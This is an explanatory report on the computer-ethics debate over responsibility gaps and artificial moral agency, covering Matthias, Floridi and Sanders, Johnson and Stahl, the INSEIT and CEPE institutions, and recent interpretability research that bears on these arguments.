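# Artificial agents and the responsibility gap in Ethics and Information Technology and at the CEPE conferences

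## The society, its conferences and its journal

Computer ethics is the branch of philosophy that deals with the moral problems computers raise, and one of its oldest questions is who is responsible when a computer causes harm. People usually blame whoever built the machine or whoever was using it. From the late 1990s, a small group of philosophers and computer scientists asked whether this still made sense for machines that act with little supervision. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that some machines create a responsibility gap because they cause harms for which we cannot justly hold any person responsible, although it seems that somebody ought to answer for them. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems are part of the moral world but are never moral agents on their own. Both papers appeared in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology*. Much of the debate around them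 took place in that journal, at the CEPE (Computer Ethics: Philosophical Enquiry) conferences and within a learned society, INSEIT (the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology).

The first CEPE conference was held in 1997, according to Old Dominion University's *ODU to Host International Conference on Computer Ethics* (2019). The Dutch philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven founded both the conference and the journal. According to INSEIT's *History*, the plans for the journal became firm in the summer of 1998 at Dartmouth College, where a representative of the publisher Kluwer attended a meeting during a conference chaired by the philosopher James Moor. The first issue appeared in 1999, and Kluwer has since become part of Springer.

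The society took longer to establish. At CEPE in London in December 1998, van den Hoven, Johnson and a few others proposed an organisation and gave themselves until CEPE 2000 to draft a charter. Everyone who attended CEPE 2000 could vote on the charter. They approved it, and INSEIT began on 1 January 2001 with Johnson as its first president.

*Ethics and Information Technology* is a peer-reviewed journal published commercially by Springer. According to Springer's overview, its purpose is dialogue between moral philosophy and information technology, and its scope includes public administration, cognitive science and law. The CEPE conference is held roughly every two years and, according to INSEIT's *CEPE Conferences*, alternates between Europe and the United States. INSEIT, a society with an elected board, sponsors CEPE. On its *News* page, it also advertises a fellows programme and a prize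 it awards every two years, named after the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum.

The society and the journal were linked more closely through their people than as institutions. Johnson was president of the society and a co-editor of the journal. Moor succeeded her as president, followed by Herman Tavani, who had been one of the society's first two directors and handled the journal's book reviews. An early issue of the journal, with an introduction by Johnson, Moor and Tavani, printed papers under the conference's title, including one on "artificial evil" by Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders, who appear later in this report as Johnson's main opponents. Because the circle was so small, its members answered objections quickly and kept using the same terms. For the same reason, agreement within the journal is weaker evidence than agreement among philosophers who had never met.

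### CEPE 2005 and its special issue

The sixth CEPE conference, held at the University of Twente in the Netherlands on 17–19 July 2005, had as its theme the ethics of new information technology. Many of its 48 papers were about systems that few people had used or that did not yet exist, whereas most computer ethics around 2000 dealt with technology already in wide use, on topics such as privacy in databases, hacking and free speech online. Brey, Floridi and Grodzinsky (2005), who edited a special issue of the journal from the conference, wrote in their *Editorial introduction* that new developments require ethical reflection "even before their consequences become visible".

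They distinguished technology that a community has long accepted, technology that only early adopters use, and technology still in development. Ethics has to proceed differently in each case. When a system is still in development, ethicists must work from plausible scenarios and will often be guessing, but the design is still open, so a good argument can change the system itself as well as the rules for using it.

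The special issue is dated 2005 but has a 2006 copyright line, and citations of its papers use either year. It opens with *Why We Need Better Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, in which Moor (2005) expected revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and neurotechnology to arrive while the digital one was still under way, and to reinforce one another. Moor argued that ethicists could not wait for those revolutions to finish. They should reassess a technology repeatedly as it changed, work alongside scientists and engineers, and develop finer tools than the standard moral theories. In *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, Brey (2006) examined surroundings full of small computers that respond to the people in them. Engineers designed such systems to give people more control, but Brey argued that the systems could just as well reduce people's freedom.

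Two other papers deal directly with artificial agents. In *Ethics and Artificial Life*, Sullins (2005) discussed the attempt to model living systems on computers, and perhaps to create new ones. The field includes "dry" artificial life, which runs as simulation, and "wet" artificial life, which uses biological material as a kind of computer. Sullins expected the wet form to supply strong evidence for the field's boldest hypothesis, that life is a set of computable functions which any medium could duplicate, and he foresaw a great cultural battle over it. He also made the more modest point that even if artificial life turned out to be only a modelling technique, researchers could use it to model moral systems and build artificial moral agents. This point connects his paper with the dispute over responsibility, since it requires no view about whether a program can be alive.

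Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach asked in the same issue how to build such an agent, or at least a machine that behaves like one. They described two basic strategies and a hybrid of the two. A top-down designer picks an ethical theory and turns it into a procedure. A bottom-up designer starts without a theory and lets acceptable behaviour develop through learning or simulated evolution, somewhat as a child learns manners. Suppose a bomb-disposal robot has to choose which of two bombs to defuse first. A top-down robot estimates the casualties for each order and chooses the order with fewer. A bottom-up robot has developed a tendency to choose well through thousands of practice cases. A hybrid might follow that tendency within a few fixed limits, such as never carrying a bomb towards a crowd.

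The purely top-down and purely bottom-up strategies each have an obvious weakness. The problem with the top-down one, as Allen explained in an interview in the Austrian Ministry of Defence's *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), is that no agent has time to compute all the consequences of an action, even with perfect information. A moral agent therefore needs dispositions to react acceptably without computing them, which is a reason for at least some bottom-up training. But nobody wrote the rules that a machine trained from the bottom up ends up following, and Matthias had derived the responsibility gap from this feature in 2004. A designer who takes Allen's advice gets a machine that copes better but is harder for its maker to predict.

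The Twente programme was partly right as a forecast. Nanotechnology has changed daily life less than Moor and others expected. Machines that act on their own, once a marginal topic in the field, became a central one. Allen, Wallach and Smit, who worked on artificial morality, soon found readers among engineers with *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), published in an IEEE magazine on intelligent systems.

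### The institutions in 2026

The society, its conferences and its journal are all still active. INSEIT's *Executive Board* page lists its presidents as Johnson (2001–2003), Moor, Tavani, Charles Ess, Philip Brey and Keith Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Missouri–St. Louis who took office in 2020. Miller and Johnson wrote together in 2008 against the idea of artificial moral agents. Members re-elected Miller, according to INSEIT's *Elections results of February 2025* (2025), and INSEIT had announced no successor on its *News & Events* page as of October 2026.

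CEPE 2025 took place at the University of Rome Tor Vergata on 24–26 September 2025, according to INSEIT's *CEPE 2025* page. Its theme was the normative and philosophical side of artificial intelligence, and the organisers invited papers on many topics, including autonomous systems and moral decision-making. INSEIT named six journals that might publish selected papers, but *Ethics and Information Technology* was not one of them, so the conference and the journal are less closely linked than they were at Twente.

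The next meeting is due to take place at the University of Turku in Finland on 26–28 May 2027, on the theme "Ethics and Artificial Intelligence". Authors have until 31 December 2026 to submit, according to INSEIT's *Call for Papers*. The topics listed on INSEIT's *CEPE 2027* page include accountability in AI-mediated systems and what new ethicists of information technology should read about earlier ones.

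Van den Hoven, now at Delft University of Technology, has edited the journal since its first issue. In April 2024 the journal's *Editors* page listed him as editor-in-chief, Noëmi Manders-Huits and Jonne Maas as managing editors, and Lucas Introna, Johnson and Helen Nissenbaum as co-editors. A WHO biography that was online in June 2026, *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*, also lists him as editor-in-chief. Readers downloaded the journal's articles about 636,000 times in 2023. For 2026 the journal invited papers on blockchains and other decentralised systems (4TU.Ethics and Technology, *Call for papers*) and on automated decision-making (Gori, *AI, Judgment and Rules*, 2025).

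The names of the three bodies reflect when they were founded. According to Müller's *The History of Digital Ethics*, the field was first called computer ethics, then took the more abstract name information ethics, and is now often called digital ethics. CEPE has kept the oldest name, computer ethics.

### Agents, patients and control

The terms used in this debate predate computers. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. A moral patient is something that others can wrong or benefit, and so owe moral consideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a drowning, in which a bystander who could jump in is the agent and the person in the water is the patient. Most adults can be either. A newborn baby is only a patient, since anyone can wrong it but nobody blames it for anything. Computers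 raise the opposite puzzle, since a machine might count as an agent of some kind even though nothing one does to it can hurt it.

"Responsible" is a looser word, and three of its senses need separating:

- **Blame** is a moral judgement on someone for a fault. We blame a surgeon who operates drunk.
- **Legal liability** is a duty in law to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. In many countries the maker of a defective kettle must compensate the person it burns, however careful the maker was.
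- **The duty to explain**, which many authors call accountability, is the duty to give an account of what happened. After a train crash the railway company owes one even if its driver was blameless.

A court may easily find someone to pay for an accident for which nobody deserves blame, so an author who reports a responsibility gap has to specify which kind of responsibility is missing. Responsibility can also mean the duties a person has from now on, as when a hospital makes one engineer responsible for checking a machine every month.

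Blame in particular depends on the control condition, the principle that a person is responsible only for what she knew enough about and could influence. A driver whose brakes fail without warning, a week after a proper service, is not to blame for the collision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy splits the principle into a causal part and a part about knowledge, and also requires that the person acted freely. Computers had complicated all three requirements before anyone wrote about learning machines.

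The standard case for the causal part is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. Over two years in the 1980s it massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The software had errors, the testing was poor, the interface was bad, the claims for the machine's reliability were exaggerated, and the people who received the accident reports did not follow them up properly. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to blame any single person, because no single failing would necessarily have been fatal without the others. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It is not yet a responsibility gap, because several people could have acted differently and the difficulty is dividing the blame among them.

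The same machine illustrates the part about knowledge. One operator testified that she had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety, and she failed to notice when the machine was set for an overdose. Trusting a machine too much can be just as harmful. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which carried an automated defence system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Two warships nearby had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but their captains assumed that Aegis gave the *Vincennes* information they lacked, so they did not object.

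Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse over time. In 1990 the computer scientist Batya Friedman discussed a programmer who released an experimental worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, which spread far faster than he had expected. She asked whether he had been negligent, given how little experience anyone had with such programs. Nobody would accept that excuse today. If that is right, part of the apparent responsibility gap around a new technology may close as people learn what it tends to do.

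Automation often takes the freedom to choose from one person and gives it to another. Tax inspectors and officials who handled student loans or speeding tickets once had some discretion in individual cases. Computer systems now decide nearly all such cases by fixed rules, and the choices lie with the managers and programmers who turn the law into decision trees. When an official can no longer let a driver off with a warning, the people who designed the system are responsible for the fine instead of the official, because control has passed to them. Matthias claims that with some machines, the people who had control lose it and nobody else takes it over.

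## Andreas Matthias's case for a responsibility gap

When his paper appeared in September 2004, Matthias worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel in Germany. He had been a programmer before he turned to philosophy, according to The Irish Times (2023), and much of the paper is about how programmers do their work. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, was concerned with learning automata, which are machines that change their own rules of behaviour as they operate. His argument runs roughly as follows:

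1. A person is justly responsible for a harm only if she had control over it (the control condition).
2. The operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the operator, because it tells the operator what the machine will do. The operator therefore answers for the machine when it works as described, and the maker answers for it when it does not.
3. A learning automaton changes its behaviour in use, in ways that neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control.
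4. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do their work.
5. So machines will cause some harms, and more of them over time, for which nobody can justly answer.

Common knowledge can take the place of a printed manual. Everybody knows how a candle behaves, so someone who burns the house down while using one properly is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people do not expect candles to explode.

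Matthias accepts that some losses are nobody's fault. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society shares the cost through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. Matthias does not directly explain why a harm done by a learning machine is not simply another accident. He expected such harms to become common as people relied more on these machines, and he thought that a widening gap would threaten both the consistency of ordinary morality and the legal idea of liability. He seems, then, to have worried about the gap partly because of its size.

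### The elevator on the 34th floor

His clearest example is an elevator. Some tall office buildings already had adaptive elevators in 2004, with software that analysed how people moved through the building and adjusted itself by trial and error to keep waiting times short. Matthias supposes that one of these elevators leaves an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a business meeting, which causes a considerable financial loss.

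The manufacturer can say that the elevator has changed its own program's parameters since delivery, in response to traffic in the building. Perhaps the manufacturer can even prove that the system will eventually reach the shortest possible overall waiting time, but nobody can use that proof to predict what the elevator will do for one person on one afternoon. The people who run the building cannot supervise the system either. In his conclusion, Matthias imagines a group of 16 elevators in a 90-floor tower and points out that no human could keep track of so many variables at that speed. He adds that even where the law holds nobody liable, as he thought would happen under German law, we can still ask who should be held morally responsible.

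Elsewhere in the paper, Matthias imagines a week-long conference on floor 34, during which the software learns to leave idle elevators there. It has to change that behaviour when the conference ends. If we combine the two passages, the executive might be stuck on the Monday after the conference, while the software tries out other places to park. No part of the elevator would be broken, and the software would be adapting as its maker intended.

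Two of the other examples have the same structure. In a second version of the Mars case, the vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and uses them to judge new ground. When it drives into a hole, the programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered on Mars. Matthias also imagines an advanced version of AIBO, a robot pet that Sony had sold since 1999. The robot learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child.

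The remaining example, a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images, fits the argument less well. Its makers meant it for places without an experienced pathologist. They made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but took less care to avoid false alarms, which can harm healthy patients. The programmer may have done the best he could, as Matthias says, but he knew about the false alarms and chose to risk them, so he had more control than the elevator's maker did. The program also doesn't need to learn anything after delivery. This looks to me like an ordinary decision to accept a risk, and Matthias half admits this in a footnote, where he says that society as a whole decides to use such a technology.

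### What the programmer loses

To show that programmers lose control over their programs, Matthias ranks programming techniques by how much control each leaves them. In ordinary procedural code, the programmer writes every instruction and can inspect the program at any moment, so she has full control and every error is hers. In a symbolic system, such as an expert system for diagnosing engine faults, she writes facts and rules, and the software searches for conclusions that follow from them. She no longer controls the order in which things happen, but Matthias does not consider this a big problem because she can still read and correct the facts and rules.

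A neural network consists of many simple units, or neurons, joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. Training on examples adjusts the weights until the network produces the desired outputs. There is no list of what it has learned for the programmer to read, so the programmer can only feed it test cases and check its outputs. Even testing is of limited use with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and adjusts itself according to the results, because the system keeps changing after the test.

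In genetic programming, a simulated process of variation and selection produces the program itself, so the programmer loses even the control that a neural network's designer has over the number of layers and the meaning of the inputs and outputs. Finally, a mobile agent, such as a program that roams the internet or a robot in somebody's flat, acts where its maker cannot see it, and she may hear of a fault only when it is too late to step in. Matthias concludes that the programmer has turned from a coder into a "creator of software organisms", and that the control she gives up passes to the machine and its surroundings.

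Reinforcement learning matters most to the argument because it makes errors unavoidable. People tend to assume that a properly built machine makes no errors, so any error must be somebody's fault. A machine that learns by trial and error cannot meet this standard. The elevator can find out whether parking on floor 10 works better than parking on floor 34 only by trying it, and if it works worse, passengers wait longer. Without such trials, the elevator could not adapt when the traffic changed. Its designer therefore has to permit errors, and Matthias calls them a precondition for learning, "not merely a product flaw".

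I think he is right about this, but it means only that some errors will occur. The designer can still limit how bad they are. A rule that the elevator must answer every call within five minutes would leave it plenty to learn, and the executive would have made the meeting. Allen's hybrid robot, with its few fixed limits, works on the same principle. But such limits help only against harms that somebody anticipated.

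### Three footnotes

Matthias deals with some of the most serious difficulties for his argument in footnotes, including one where he says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together. Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, published in the *International Review of Information Ethics*, objected that the law often holds people liable without requiring that they had control. In certain circumstances, parents must pay for damage their children do, and pet owners and factory owners are similarly liable. One old principle behind such rules is that whoever takes the profit should also bear the losses. Marino and Tamburrini concluded that there is no gap, because the law can extend these rules to learning robots. But such rules assign liability without establishing blame, so Matthias's argument is much stronger about blame than about liability.

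In another footnote, Matthias concedes that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling elevators of this type if the manual did not warn buyers properly. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. But the point is not very different, because if the manual does warn buyers properly, the building's owner switches the elevator on knowing that it will sometimes behave badly. Matthias's own account of manuals implies that such an operator accepts responsibility. So somebody seems to be responsible for the risk in either case, even if nobody is responsible for the half-hour wait itself. Matthias may have moved in this direction himself, since The Irish Times reported in 2023 that he held that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

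Matthias writes that it will typically be impossible to predict or control how the surroundings influence a learning machine. In his third footnote, the most important one, he adds "Except statistically" but then dismisses the exception. If 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their best performance, he says, this does not guarantee against errors and so does not usefully answer the question of responsibility.

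A manufacturer that sells a thousand elevators matching Matthias's figure can expect about thirty to fall short by more than 1%, although it cannot say which ones. If this is enough knowledge for responsibility, the manufacturer has knowingly exposed people to a risk of known size, and the third premise fails. We often judge people on this basis. A driver who speeds past a school is not excused because he did not know that a child would step out that day. If responsibility instead requires a guarantee, ordinary machines don't meet that standard either, because cables snap and brakes fail at some small rate and no maker can say when. The gap would then have existed long before anybody built a learning machine. Matthias needs a standard between these two, and he does not provide one.

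Marino and Tamburrini reject the gap but give the best reasons for taking the footnote seriously. They discuss "probably approximately correct" learning, a theory of machine learning. Roughly, a task is learnable in this sense if a program with enough examples and a reasonable amount of computing time will, with probability at least 1 − δ, find a rule that is wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases, however small we make δ and ε. With ε at 0.01, such a rule fails at most once in a hundred cases on average, but the theory puts no limit on how disastrous that one failure may be. The theory also assumes that the examples come from a fixed probability distribution. A building with changing traffic does not provide one, and changing traffic is the reason someone would install a learning elevator there.

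So the footnote's argument is hasty but has some merit. A maker can use statistics to estimate how often trouble will occur without knowing what the trouble will be. There could therefore still be a responsibility gap where nobody could have estimated the kind of harm or how likely it was. The elevator is a poor example of this, because a long wait is the most obvious thing that can go wrong with one.

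### The technical premises in 2026

Matthias held that practically useful machines would have to learn during operation, with no clear line between training and use. By contrast, large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, mostly learn before release, and then their weights stay fixed. *Memento-Skills* (2026) attributes this to the cost and complexity of updating them continually. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), providers revise their models centrally every few weeks or months, not after each conversation.

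*In-Cell Learning* (2026) gives a reason that bears more directly on responsibility, which is that a model loses its certification if it changes after release. Its benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests apply only to the exact set of parameters that people tested. Matthias offered society a choice between giving up learning machines and living with the gap. A third option, which he did not expect to be practical, is to stop the learning before release.

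This is only a partial escape, though, because an agent built on a fixed model can still keep a memory outside it. The system in *Memento-Skills* retrieves a stored skill, tries it on a new task and rewrites the skill based on the result, without changing the weights. The operator of such a system may again face behaviour that the maker never tested, although an outside memory should be easier to inspect or erase than a change in the weights.

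A fixed model can also surprise its makers without learning anything new. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to AI agents because users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over what an agent does, which makes it hard to blame any one individual. This claim is weaker than Matthias's, since hardly anyone has complete control over anything, and the difficulty of blaming one individual is the problem of many hands, familiar from the Therac-25.

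Matthias also claimed that we cannot look at the information stored in a neural network or see what is missing from it. Researchers have since made progress on both. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and that 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job.

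Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that facts are spread over many neurons, as Matthias said, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They addressed missing information in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), which examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how.

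Researchers can read some parts of a neural network, so calling it a black box needs qualification, but reading the parts is not the same as predicting what the whole will do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that a short description of a neuron was enough to predict with 95% accuracy whether it would fire in a given passage, as against random text. But a model's answer depends on a great many neurons acting together, and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) grows with the size of the model. The largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

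The maker also does not know what inputs will arrive. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that researchers took up interpretability partly because models behave in new ways in unexpected situations. A description of a model that holds for ordinary text may not apply in those situations.

This research can already help to explain a failure afterwards. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks and now invests heavily in finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Finding such causes gives makers back some of the control that Matthias thought they had lost. He was not worried about symbolic systems, because people could check and correct them. A maker who finds the cause of an accident and does not fix it is to blame if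 it causes another.

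## Can a computer be a moral agent?

If no person can justly answer for what a learning machine does, as Matthias claimed, perhaps the machine itself should. A month before his paper appeared, Luciano Floridi and J.W. Sanders defended part of this idea in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (*Minds and Machines*, 2004). They argued that something can be a moral agent without free will or mental states, and they called this "mind-less morality". Johnson wrote her 2006 paper against views of this kind.

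### Agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. An interactive system changes its state in response to outside events. An autonomous one can also change its state without them, and an adaptable one can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features someone uses to observe and describe it.

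Floridi (2013), in *The Ethics of Information*, restated the argument and illustrated it with MENACE, a noughts-and-crosses machine that Donald Michie made out of matchboxes around 1961. MENACE has a box for each of the 304 positions it can face, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. An operator picks a bead at random and plays that move. After a defeat the operator removes the beads that were played, and after a draw or a win he adds more of them, so the machine eventually stops losing. The learning is not visible in a single game, but over a whole tournament the style of play changes, and at that level MENACE is adaptable and therefore an agent. At the level of the boxes' contents, MENACE follows a fixed procedure for moving beads and is not an agent.

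For Floridi, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. He imagines two agents in a hospital, H and W, whom we observe through a security camera. Both monitor a patient, make flexible decisions and revise their procedures when a treatment fails. H kills the patient, and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a program. Floridi argues that if we cannot tell which is which, we should accept both as moral agents.

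He concedes that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program, so he separates accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable, in his sense, if it is the source of something good or bad, whereas the word more commonly refers to a duty to explain. It is responsible only if it also had the right intentional states, such as knowing what it was doing. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a buried child is accountable for saving her, even though the search is only a game to the dog. Oedipus is accountable for killing his father but not responsible for it, because he had tried to avoid doing so. When an artificial agent does harm, people should repair, disconnect or delete it, and its engineers remain responsible for its design.

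This leaves Matthias's problem largely unsolved. Matthias asked who deserves blame, and a machine that is accountable in Floridi's sense deserves none. Calling the elevator the source of the executive's delay identifies what to adjust, which the building's owner presumably already knew.

### The condition that computers fail

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, complained that the debate forced people to choose between two mistakes. Some claimed that computers are moral agents, and others replied that computers have nothing to do with morality. She wanted to say that computers matter morally without being agents. To show why they are not agents, she set out five conditions that behaviour has to meet to count as action, which she took from joint work with Thomas Powers:

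1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, and one of these is an intending to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient, whom it can help or harm.

Computers meet the last four conditions fairly easily. Suppose a hospital computer sends a signal that turns off a life-support machine. The signal is an outward event, the computer's internal state caused it, it has an effect, and the effect harms a patient. Only the first condition is in doubt. Johnson denies that computers have mental states, but she puts more weight on the claim that even if we called some of a computer's states mental, none would be an intending to act, because an intending to act arises from the agent's freedom.

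She explains this with two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both believe she is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun within reach. John picks it up and shoots, while Jack does nothing. Only John formed an intending to act, and Johnson traces this difference to their freedom. She admits that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious", but thinks nobody could be accountable for anything without it.

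The example shows that beliefs and desires are not enough for action, but it is less clear that it shows what freedom is. If John and Jack are alike in every relevant way, and nothing beforehand settles which of them will shoot, it's hard to see why the shooting is John's fault rather than his bad luck. Partly for this reason, many philosophers, known as compatibilists, hold that people can act freely even if earlier causes settled what they would do, as long as they act on their own reasons. A compatibilist could accept all five of Johnson's conditions and still think that a deterministic machine might one day meet them.

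Floridi would drop the first condition. He argues that nobody has reliable access to another agent's mental states, so we should judge agents by what we can observe. But people infer intentions from behaviour all the time. To decide between murder and accident, a court looks at whether the accused bought the poison the day before. Johnson can agree that we should be careful about ascribing intentions, since we cannot see them directly, and still keep them in the definition of a moral agent.

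### Designer, artefact and user

Johnson does grant computers a kind of intentionality, a philosopher's word for being directed at something. This is different from intending to act, and it requires no mind. An artefact has it because a designer made it "poised" to behave in certain ways when it receives certain inputs. A search engine, for instance, turns typed words into a list of results. Its programmers did not specify every possible list, but they designed the process that produces them. A stick also responds to what people do with it, since it will hit a rock if someone swings it at one, but on Johnson's account it has no intentionality because nobody designed it to do so.

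This is why she calls computers moral entities. People make and use them for purposes, and the way they are poised to behave affects what people can do and are likely to do. When someone acts with a computer, the action therefore has three parts: the designer's intentionality, the artefact's and the user's. Johnson wants us to evaluate all three. Like a prosthetic limb, the artefact lets the user act in a way they otherwise could not, but it would do nothing without a designer to make it and a user to set it going.

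Johnson's first test case is a landmine that soldiers bury during a battle. Many years later, a child steps on it and dies. Johnson thinks it would be a mistake to say the mine did this by itself, even though nobody else was near it and nobody meant to kill that child, because that would treat the mine like a falling rock. Designers made the mine to explode when anyone heavy enough stepped on it, and soldiers chose the field. Their intentions explain why it was there and why it went off.

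The second case is closer to Matthias's learning automata. A program searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each one it finds. It also learns from its attempts which technique works best on each kind of machine, so after a while neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. Johnson argues that the learning changes nothing, because the program learns in the way its designer programmed it to learn. If the designer and the user do not know what it will do, this means only that they "are engaging in risky behavior". They chose to make and release something whose effects they could not foresee.

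This is a direct challenge to Matthias, although Johnson doesn't mention him. Matthias treated the maker's inability to predict a machine as an excuse, while Johnson treats it as a description of what the maker did wrong, or at least of the risk the maker took. She is clearly right about the worm, but that is an easy case because its makers wanted it to break into other people's computers. The adaptive elevator has a harmless purpose, and a careful manufacturer may have had good reasons to sell it. People who take reasonable risks don't deserve blame just because one goes badly. A surgeon who performs a sensible operation, for example, is not at fault because one patient in two hundred dies of it. So the triad shows that designers and users are always involved in what a machine does, and that their choices can be judged. Whether they deserve blame depends on how large the risk was, what they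 did to reduce it and what they hoped to gain.

The triad also leaves the problem of many hands unsolved. Each of its human members may stand for many people, as Johnson recognises when she mentions teams of designers, but she gives no rule for dividing responsibility among them.

### What the camera leaves out

Johnson also uses the triad to object to levels of abstraction. She agrees that people can describe a computer in different ways for different purposes. She even thinks that speaking of a computer as a separate object is an abstraction, since computers exist only within the work of the people who make, install and use them. But she denies that every level is relevant to moral agency. We cannot judge whether a machine acts independently of its designers and users at a level that leaves them out. She and Keith Miller returned to the dispute in the same journal with Johnson and Miller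 (2008), *Un-making artificial moral agents*, where they credited Floridi and Sanders with drawing attention to the moral status of computers that perform tasks for people.

In the hospital case, the security camera shows H and W at the bedside, but not the company that sold the program, the manager who put it in charge of a patient or the tests that somebody skipped. H and W look alike in the footage partly because it leaves out what distinguishes them. The footage is enough for a nurse who has to decide what to switch off, but it lacks most of what matters to an inquiry into why the patient died.

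Floridi accepts that anyone who adopts a level of abstraction needs to justify the choice, so he and Johnson are closer than they seem. His reply to critics who want to look at the code is that if a full explanation of a machine's behaviour showed that it was not a moral agent, neuroscience might one day show the same about people. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that moral agency disappears once we understand the mechanism. It also counts against *The ethics of designing artificial agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008), which relied on the designer's view of the program to argue that designers remain responsible. It does not answer Johnson's complaint that the chosen level hides other people, because neuroscience won't reveal a company that designed a person and sold them to a user.

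### Can computers never be moral agents?

Johnson concludes that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents. "Can never be" is the much stronger claim, and her support for it is weak. She considers the suggestion that neural networks might have a freedom of their own because they are non-deterministic. She first replies that they are not free in the way humans are, then decides it may be more accurate to say that we cannot know whether they are or will be. Humans and computers have different kinds of bodies, which is some reason to doubt that their freedom would be alike. But if we cannot know whether a machine's indeterminism resembles human freedom, we cannot know that it never will. Her argument gives us a reason not to call computers moral agents yet.

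She might also defend "never" by stressing "independent". However freely future computers behave, she says, they will still be products of human decisions. If an independent agent is one that does not owe its existence and purpose to other people, no computer can be one. But this makes the claim true by definition and leaves open whether a computer could deserve blame. Parents may have a child to inherit the family firm and raise her to run it, but she is still to blame if she embezzles from it. A machine with real freedom would be in a similar position.

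Johnson's last argument is practical. She thinks attributing independent agency to computers is dangerous because people will then stop paying attention to those who design and deploy them. They may come to believe that technology develops by its own logic, which nobody can influence, and so stop trying. This is a good reason to be careful about how we talk, but it isn't evidence about whether computers are moral agents, and it would apply just as much if some of them were.

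Most of the triad holds even without the claim that computers will never be moral agents. The landmine analysis requires only that people designed and buried the mine, and the worm analysis requires only that the worm's makers took a risk. Neither depends on what future computers will be like. Brey (2014) took a similar position without that claim. He called artefacts with moral implications "moral factors", denied that they are moral agents, and thought that even advanced robots capable of moral deliberation would *likely* lack some of what full moral agency requires.

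If a machine did become a moral agent in the strong sense, Johnson would lose the guarantee that blame always ends with human beings, because some of it might belong to the machine. Its makers and users would still have to answer for their part. In the same way, a hospital that employs an incompetent doctor has to answer for hiring and supervising him, even though he is a moral agent and has to answer for his own mistakes.

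### Quasi-responsibility

*Responsible computers?* (Stahl 2006), printed directly after Johnson's paper in the journal, avoids the question of agency. Stahl starts from the idea that people ascribe responsibility to one another for social purposes, mainly so that rewards and punishments will encourage good behaviour. Computers fail the usual conditions for responsibility because they are not free, have no intentions, and can't be deterred, since they fear nothing. But Stahl points out that people often fail these conditions too, since they rarely know all the effects of what they do or have much power over them. He therefore asks whether it would be useful to ascribe responsibility to a computer anyway. He recognises that this usefulness would not make the computer responsible, so he uses the term "quasi-responsibility" instead.

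His example is the planning software of a large multinational company. It collects data, models markets and shapes decisions that can cost people their jobs. Thousands of people have contributed to it, and its outputs can rarely be traced to any of them. Critics of the company who hold the system itself quasi-responsible can attach consequences to it directly. They might make it shameful to use, or a court might "sentence it to death" by forbidding its use.

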